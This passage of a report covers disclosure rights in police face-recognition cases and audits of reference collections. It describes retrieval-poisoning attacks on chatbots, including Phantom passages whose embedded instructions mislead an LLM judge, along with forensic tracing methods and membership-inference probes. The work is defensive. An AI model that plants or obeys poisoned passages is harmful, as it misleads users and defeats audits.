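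In Liu and colleagues' test with planted posts, only about half of the answers that cited a post about the invented concept repeated its details. A list of citations may therefore include pages that had no visible effect on the answer.

An operator can instead show users the passages that the retriever gave the model. This list is more reliable because ordinary software records it, whereas a language model can make up a citation. But the list doesn't show which passages affected the answer. To test this, the operator can remove one passage at a time and ask the question again, which takes five extra runs for five passages. If two passages make the same false claim, however, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and the test will wrongly suggest that neither had any effect.

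### What a defendant can learn about a face search

On 29 November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from security footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives sent the footage to the New York Police Department instead. An officer there made a new still, searched the department's own databases and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked Arteaga's picture from sets of six photographs, although one of them had not been in the shop during the robbery.

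Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's source code, its error rates and any edited versions of the probe. One item covered the database:

- how many photographs it held
- how police obtained them
- how long police kept them
- how often police purged the database
- how a person could get removed
- who had access
- how police maintained it
- its privacy policy.

Prosecutors handed over the top ten candidates for each probe, with their scores. Many probes had two lists, which suggested that the police had searched more than one database or used more than one program, but the defence couldn't tell which.

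The trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because the New York police held it. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of all 13 items. The court treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team because they had run the search at the prosecution's request. It also explained that a bad search can mislead witnesses through no fault of their own, because if police build a set of photographs around a mistaken match, witnesses can't choose the real robber's picture.

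Facts about the database would have helped the defence interpret the two searches. The first may have failed because the robber was not in New Jersey's gallery, or because the image was poor. The second compared the robber's image with a new set of faces, and a search without a threshold always returns somebody. An expert who doesn't know the size and contents of the New York gallery can't estimate how likely it was to contain a convincing look-alike.

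Arteaga never received the details. The New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then, Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He had denied the robbery but pleaded guilty so he could return to his children. Tamar Lerer, who heads the public defender's forensic science unit, said that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to comply with the ruling.

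Search logs may also be deleted before a court rules on a request for disclosure. The trial judge ruled on Arteaga's request about two and a half years after the search. Under a rule like the EU's, which requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, the log could have been deleted by then, although the police file might have preserved some of the details.

### The 2026 ruling

New Jersey's highest court narrowed the right in June 2026. During the investigation of a fatal shooting in Jersey City, an informant recognised a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. Police searched for his profile picture, and the results included Tybear Miles. No witness identified Miles as the gunman.

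Prosecutors produced four pages of results from what appeared to be two searches. One ranked Miles eighth out of ten. The opinion describes the top five pictures from the other search as Miles in one place and as five other people elsewhere. The state police had no record of a request in the case, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools and materials police had used and how. The prosecution had argued that the search was only an investigative tool that it would not use at trial, and that the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. The court said that defendants would need this basic information about tools and materials in most cases, but it refused to apply Arteaga's 13 items automatically. A defendant must show a particular need to get secret material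 such as source code.

Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement* lists the reference database among the key items that police must identify. The court required "information as to the database", but it did not say whether this includes all eight facts that Arteaga's lawyers requested. A prosecutor might argue that the database's name is enough, but Miles could not learn from the name whether the gallery held thousands of pictures or millions, or whether it included the other men in the footage.

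### Searches that police do not mention

These rights help only defendants who know that a search took place. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Miami police had made at least 186 arrests after face searches since 2020, and that fewer than 7% of the people arrested were told about the technology. In a Cleveland murder case from the same year, police used Clearview to identify a suspect but left this out of their application for a warrant to search a home. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found there, and prosecutors appealed.

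Some suppliers make police sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the New Jersey Monitor. Only a lawsuit revealed that New York's police had used Clearview, after a court ordered the department to release records in 2022. New Jersey's attorney general had banned Clearview in 2020, so a New Jersey detective who sent a picture to New York could, in principle, have had it compared with a gallery that New Jersey police were not allowed to use. Nothing suggests this happened in Arteaga's case, where the matching picture was an old New York police photograph.

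Maryland's 2024 law requires prosecutors to disclose that police used face recognition, name the system and describe the databases the police searched, so the defence doesn't have to guess that a search took place before asking about it.

### Objections to disclosure

An operator has good reason to publish the types of sources in its collection but not its filter settings. Disclosing the sources can help attackers, since someone who learns that a chatbot relies on a small public forum knows where to post false text. But the chatbot's citations may reveal this already, and PoisonedRAG worked without the attacker being able to read the collection. Secrecy matters more for the defences. An attacker who could repeatedly test one filter got nearly all the poisoned documents past it.

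Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The European Commission tried to accommodate them in its template by asking for less detail about licensed and private data than about public data sets. The number of photographs in a police gallery and the rules for removing them are much less commercially sensitive than source code. In Arteaga's case, prosecutors never said they were withholding information to protect a company's secrets. If a secret is real, New Jersey courts can order a defence expert to keep it confidential.

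The hardest objection to disclosure concerns the people in the collection. Publishing a watchlist would warn suspects and could ruin the reputation of someone listed by mistake. Even disclosure to a single defendant can expose other people. The candidate lists in Arteaga's case contained people who may have had nothing in common with the robber except a similar face, but his lawyers needed those lists to argue that someone else might be guilty.

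These objections are reasons to give different people different information. The New Jersey Supreme Court did this when it separated basic facts from source code. A similar division for reference collections in general might look like this:

| Recipient | Information | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Types of sources, approximate size, rules for entry and removal, and who is responsible | No names or individual records |
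| User | The passages behind an answer, with their sources and dates | Only passages the user may see |
| Person affected | The fact of the search, the collection and its version, and the person's own record | Details about other people go to a lawyer, under a court order if necessary |
| Regulator | The full inventory, search logs and security settings | A duty of confidentiality |

Police would sometimes need to delay telling a suspect about a search while an investigation continued. The delay should have an end date, because someone who never learns of a search can't challenge the record it returned.

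## How can a reference collection be audited?

An auditor with access to an operator's records can reconstruct a single output, such as a wrong answer or the search that led to an arrest. The auditor can also check samples from the whole collection. Both methods depend on what the operator saved at the time.

### What to save

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer in March that she has 90 days to return a coat. In May the shop refuses the coat, because its policy allows 30 days. To find out what went wrong, an auditor needs this record:

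| Item | In this case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The customer's question, and the search phrase the system made from it | Many systems rewrite a question before searching |
| Collection version | The inventory for that day | Shows what the search could have found |
| Items returned | The text of four passages, with their scores | Shows what the model received |
| Model | Its exact version, settings and standing instructions | A later version may answer differently |
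| Output and action | "90 days", and the refusal in May | Connects the answer to the harm |

For a face search, the record would include the probe image, the version of the gallery searched, the threshold, the candidates with their scores, the officer who reviewed them, and what police did next. The EU's logging requirement for remote biometric identification covers only part of this.

Saving the retrieved passages is safer than planning to repeat the search, because many fast indexes find the closest items only approximately, and a rebuilt index can return slightly different ones. Storage is also cheap: a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day from five passages of 1,000 characters each uses about 50 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes a year.

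For an auditor to check live web sources, the AI agent has to save each page as it received it. The page may have changed by the time the auditor visits, and a website can show an agent different text from what it shows a person, even on the same day. With the saved copies, an auditor can reproduce the model's answer but not the web search, because nobody outside the search company can restore its index as it was at the time of the search.

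### Tracing a wrong answer to a passage

The auditor gives the saved passages back to the same model and asks the customer's question again. A model may answer the same input differently each time, so in this invented example the auditor asks ten times with each combination of passages.

| Passages given to the model | Runs that answer "90 days" |
|---|---|
| All four | 9 of 10 |
| All except B, "Update: the return period is now 90 days" | 7 of 10 |
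| All except C, "Christmas offer: return gifts within 90 days" | 8 of 10 |
| All except B and C | 0 of 10 |

Removing passage B or C alone makes little difference, so a hurried auditor might clear both, but removing them together stops the error. This test identifies which passages caused the answer, but not whether the cause was an attack or poor maintenance. The provenance records show that someone used a contractor's account to add B nine days before the customer asked, while C is a genuine offer that expired a year ago. The shop should delete B and investigate the account, but C only needed an expiry date.

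Finally, the auditor should search the whole collection again without B and C. Two other passages will take their places in the results, and one of them may repeat the false claim.

### Automatic tracing

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first system of its kind. The system starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the five closest passages and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the passages the model flags, searches again, and stops when it has found five that look harmless. The operator can then delete the flagged passages and repeat the question. If the wrong answer remains, the likely cause is the model's own training.

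RAGOrigin comes from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*. It goes down the ranked list in groups of five and has the model answer from each group alone, until half of the groups no longer give the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Each candidate u gets a responsibility score,

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

where ES is its similarity to the question, SC measures how well its text predicts the question, and GC measures how likely it makes the wrong answer. The system first puts all three on the same scale. It then splits the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring one as poisoned.

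*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes TRACE, a method that doesn't depend on a user complaint. TRACE measures how strongly each word in the retrieved passages affects the model's tendency to begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:". It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least four of five passages and pass a second check. The calculation requires the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't run it.

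| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Up to 2.7% of honest passages | Up to 3.2% of poisoned passages |
| RAGForensics, in RAGOrigin's tests of the Phantom attack | 2% to 4% of honest passages | 79% to 87% of poisoned passages |
| RAGOrigin | Up to 3% of honest passages | About 1% of poisoned passages or less |
| TRACE, balanced setting | 13% of questions without an attack | 12% of questions with one |

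RAGForensics did badly against Phantom because Phantom's passages contain instructions that misled the language model judging them. RAGOrigin avoids this weakness by calculating probabilities instead of asking a language model to judge the passages. It took about two seconds and cost less than a twentieth of a cent per wrong answer.

RAGOrigin's low error rates were measured on cases in which an attack had definitely succeeded. Because it always splits the candidates into two groups, it will also flag some passages when the real cause is an honest mistake. The poisoned passages were unusually easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question, word for word, in all 500 poisoned texts they checked from RAGOrigin's tests and in none of 9,500 clean ones. RAGForensics' tests used similar passages. Neither method has been shown to work as well on poisoned passages that don't contain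 the target question verbatim.

TRACE can raise false alarms when passages agree because they are right. It did so in 39% of tests on 17 sets of genuine passages chosen for their agreement. It also isn't designed to catch a single poisoned document. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, TRACE will raise about 88 correct alarms and 13,000 false ones per 100,000 questions. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first screen.

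### What to sample in a face gallery

A gallery audit should cover the entries and the searches separately, since police can search a lawful gallery for a bad reason.

To check the entries, the auditor draws records at random and compares each with its source. The auditor checks whether the warrant still stands, whether the case ended in an acquittal, and whether the face is large and sharp enough to search. If 50 of 1,000 sampled photographs should have been deleted, the estimate for the whole gallery is 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. In a gallery of 19 million photographs, that means roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million unlawful entries. The size of the gallery hardly affects the margin, so even a very large collection needs only a modest sample.

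Random sampling often misses rare problems. If one entry in 10,000 is a malicious addition, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no malicious entries about 90% of the time. The auditor should therefore also look directly at suspicious entries, such as pictures that cause many alerts or that one employee added in bulk. Where the records allow, the auditor can count the whole gallery by age, sex and ethnic group, because that mix affects who is falsely matched.

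Auditors need a separate sample of searches. British police make more than 25,000 searches a month in the Police National Database, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. An auditor could draw 400 and check whether each has a case number, a reason and a suitable probe image. A false reason looks the same as a true one in the log, so the auditor also has to check some of the reasons against the case files.

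To look for unlogged searches, an auditor can take a random set of arrests and check their files for signs of a face search that is missing from the log. This would also catch a detective who sent the picture to another force.

### What government audits have found

Inspectors have found problems at every stage, from the stored photographs to the arrest.

*Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* records that the British government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS) to inspect face searches after the National Physical Laboratory's test found bias in the police software. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Officers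 had also searched with images that were blurred or showed several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. Others made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited five police forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It told forces to keep clearer records of where their images came from, how the images were used and who received them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better in live face recognition than in searches after a crime, perhaps because live cameras attract campaigners and lawsuits. But searches after a crime use a much larger gallery, and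 the people in it seldom learn about the searches.

In Scotland, a review found that police could not search a "sizeable portion" of their custody photographs. A software fault had saved the pictures below the recommended size, and compression had made them worse, Computer Weekly reported. Police could therefore search for someone whose photograph they held and find nothing. Searches also fail when the culprit has never been arrested, though Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate to the poor pictures. The review found almost no data on how police used the searches, so nobody could tell how much each cause contributed.

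New York's police ran about 26,000 face searches, and about 8,700 skipped a supervisor's check, according to *Biometrics* (2026), a post by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. A missing check doesn't mean that the match was wrong, but the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 after a face search, suggests what a check can catch. Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, told The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that police were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. A face template doesn't include height, so only somebody who read the case file could have noticed the difference.

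A supervisor's signature isn't enough either. Liberty Investigates reports that a police force would not call the arrest of a man named Choudhury racial profiling, because officers had first assessed the images themselves. If the officers already knew which face the software had picked, their agreement was weak evidence. The record should therefore include what the reviewer had seen before deciding.

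Auditors also have to look at suppliers. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a US government audit of airport face recognition found a supplier could copy travellers' passport and driving licence pictures without the agency knowing. A log that records only the agency's own staff would not show such copying.

### Testing a collection from outside

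A newspaper that suspects a chatbot of using its articles usually can't inspect the collection the chatbot searches, but it can ask the chatbot questions that only a particular article answers. Researchers call this membership inference, and Xu and colleagues list several versions. In one, the tester compares the chatbot's output with the document's text. In another, the Interrogation Attack, the tester asks a series of ordinary-looking questions whose answers depend on the document being in the collection.

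Suppose the newspaper writes 30 such questions about an article on a village flood, and the chatbot answers 18 correctly. The newspaper then asks similar questions about unpublished articles, which the chatbot can't have seen, and it guesses 20% correctly. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing at least 18 of the first 30 correctly at that rate is about one in 540,000.

That figure rules out luck but not other explanations:

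- The model may have learned the facts in training. Using an article published after the model's training ended avoids this.
- Another site may have reported the same details.
- The chatbot may have opened the article on the live web at that moment, without storing it. The newspaper can take a test page down and ask again, though a search company's stored copy may survive for days.

The test can also miss an article that is in the collection if the retriever returns a different passage or the operator blocks questions that look like probing. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Interrogation Attack, which needed 30 questions and less than two cents per document. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of absent documents, it detected about twice as many of the documents present as earlier methods did. That false positive rate is still too high for a large archive.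 A newspaper that tested 10,000 articles separately would get about 100 false positives if the chatbot had used none of them.

These tests were first developed as attacks and can still be used that way. A stranger who can find out whether an article is in a newspaper's collection might also find out whether a patient's file is in a hospital's. Operators therefore have a good reason to block the tests, but doing so also stops researchers and publishers from using them.

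### Watermarked documents

A publisher can instead mark its text in advance. The simplest mark is an invented detail, like the false streets that mapmakers once added to catch people who copied their maps. An invented detail is easy to recognise in an answer, but it misleads readers and can spread to other sites.

*Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) hides the mark in the choice of words. A language model rewrites each document while a secret key divides the possible next words into "green" and "red" at every step, and the model favours green ones. Readers see ordinary prose. A chatbot that retrieves the documents tends to reuse some of their wording, so its answers contain slightly too many green words. The owner pools the answers to many questions and calculates

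z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of words and G the number of green ones, if half of all words are green by chance. With 1,080 green words out of 2,000, z is about 3.6, which would happen by luck about once in 6,000 tests. Ward did better than every rival method in its authors' experiments, and because it tests the whole collection at once, it avoids the problem of 10,000 separate tests.

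The method fails when the chatbot uses its own words. If the green share falls from 54% to 51%, the owner needs 32,000 words, 16 times as much text, for equally strong evidence. Short answers such as dates have almost no wording to mark. Many publishers would also refuse to let a model rewrite their articles, and nobody can reword a quotation or a statute.

A positive result shows that the marked text reached the system, but it may have come through a licensed partner site, so the owner still has to check its contracts. Under Advocate General Szpunar's proposal, a chatbot may report the facts of a free article in new words, so a membership test that detects only those facts would not prove anything unlawful. Evidence that the article's wording survived is closer to what the publisher has to show, although a few extra green words don't make an answer a close retelling.

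### Sensitive logs and convenient samples

The logs that make an audit possible also put privacy at risk. Chatbot logs need as much protection as logs of face searches, because a year of someone's questions may reveal illnesses, debts and plans to resign. An operator can reduce the risk by storing logs separately, encrypting them, and recording everyone who opens them. It can also delete the full text after a fixed period and keep only counts, but an auditor can't reconstruct past searches from counts, so the operator should keep the full text at least until the deadline for complaints has passed.

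An inspection also covers only a short time, so a police force that knows the date can delete its expired photographs the week before. To prevent this, auditors can choose a past date at random and ask for the gallery as it stood then. This works only if the operator deposited a signed hash of each day's inventory with a third party at the time. Otherwise, it could alter the old version too.

The operator may also influence what the auditor sees. The ICO agreed the scope of its first police audit with the two forces, South Wales and Gwent, and said it was "encouraged" by the results, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. Agreeing a scope is normal in a cooperative audit and saves time, but it can leave out the worst part. It is safer for the operator to hand over a complete list of searches and for the auditor to pick the sample.

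An auditor who has to ask the right question will miss faults that only the operator knows about, and even regular contact may not reveal them. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said that the office had only just learned of the bias in the national police software, despite frequent meetings with the Home Office and police.

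### Who could do the work

For police galleries, Britain already has an inspectorate that understands investigations but can't order a force to change how it handles data, and a regulator that can. The watchdog that the Home Office plans could combine the two roles, but Parliament would need to give it the powers to do so, including powers to enter without notice, copy complete logs, choose its own samples and run test searches. Operators and their suppliers would also need a duty to report known faults without being asked.

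How much of an audit is published also matters. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, note that the US inspector general released only a summary of the airport audit. Publishing some details could help a thief, but outsiders can't judge from a summary whether the agency has fixed the problem.

No public body could inspect every company's document store. Private auditors could check most of them, as accountants check company finances, but each company would pay its own auditor and could hire a more lenient one the next year. A regulator could limit this by choosing the auditors itself or by repeating a few audits each year.

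Researchers and publishers who test from outside need different protection. Asking 30 questions about each of 10,000 articles takes 300,000 queries, which an operator may treat as abuse and block. A law could require large chatbot providers to accept such tests from approved auditors, while limiting the number of queries and banning tests for private individuals' records.
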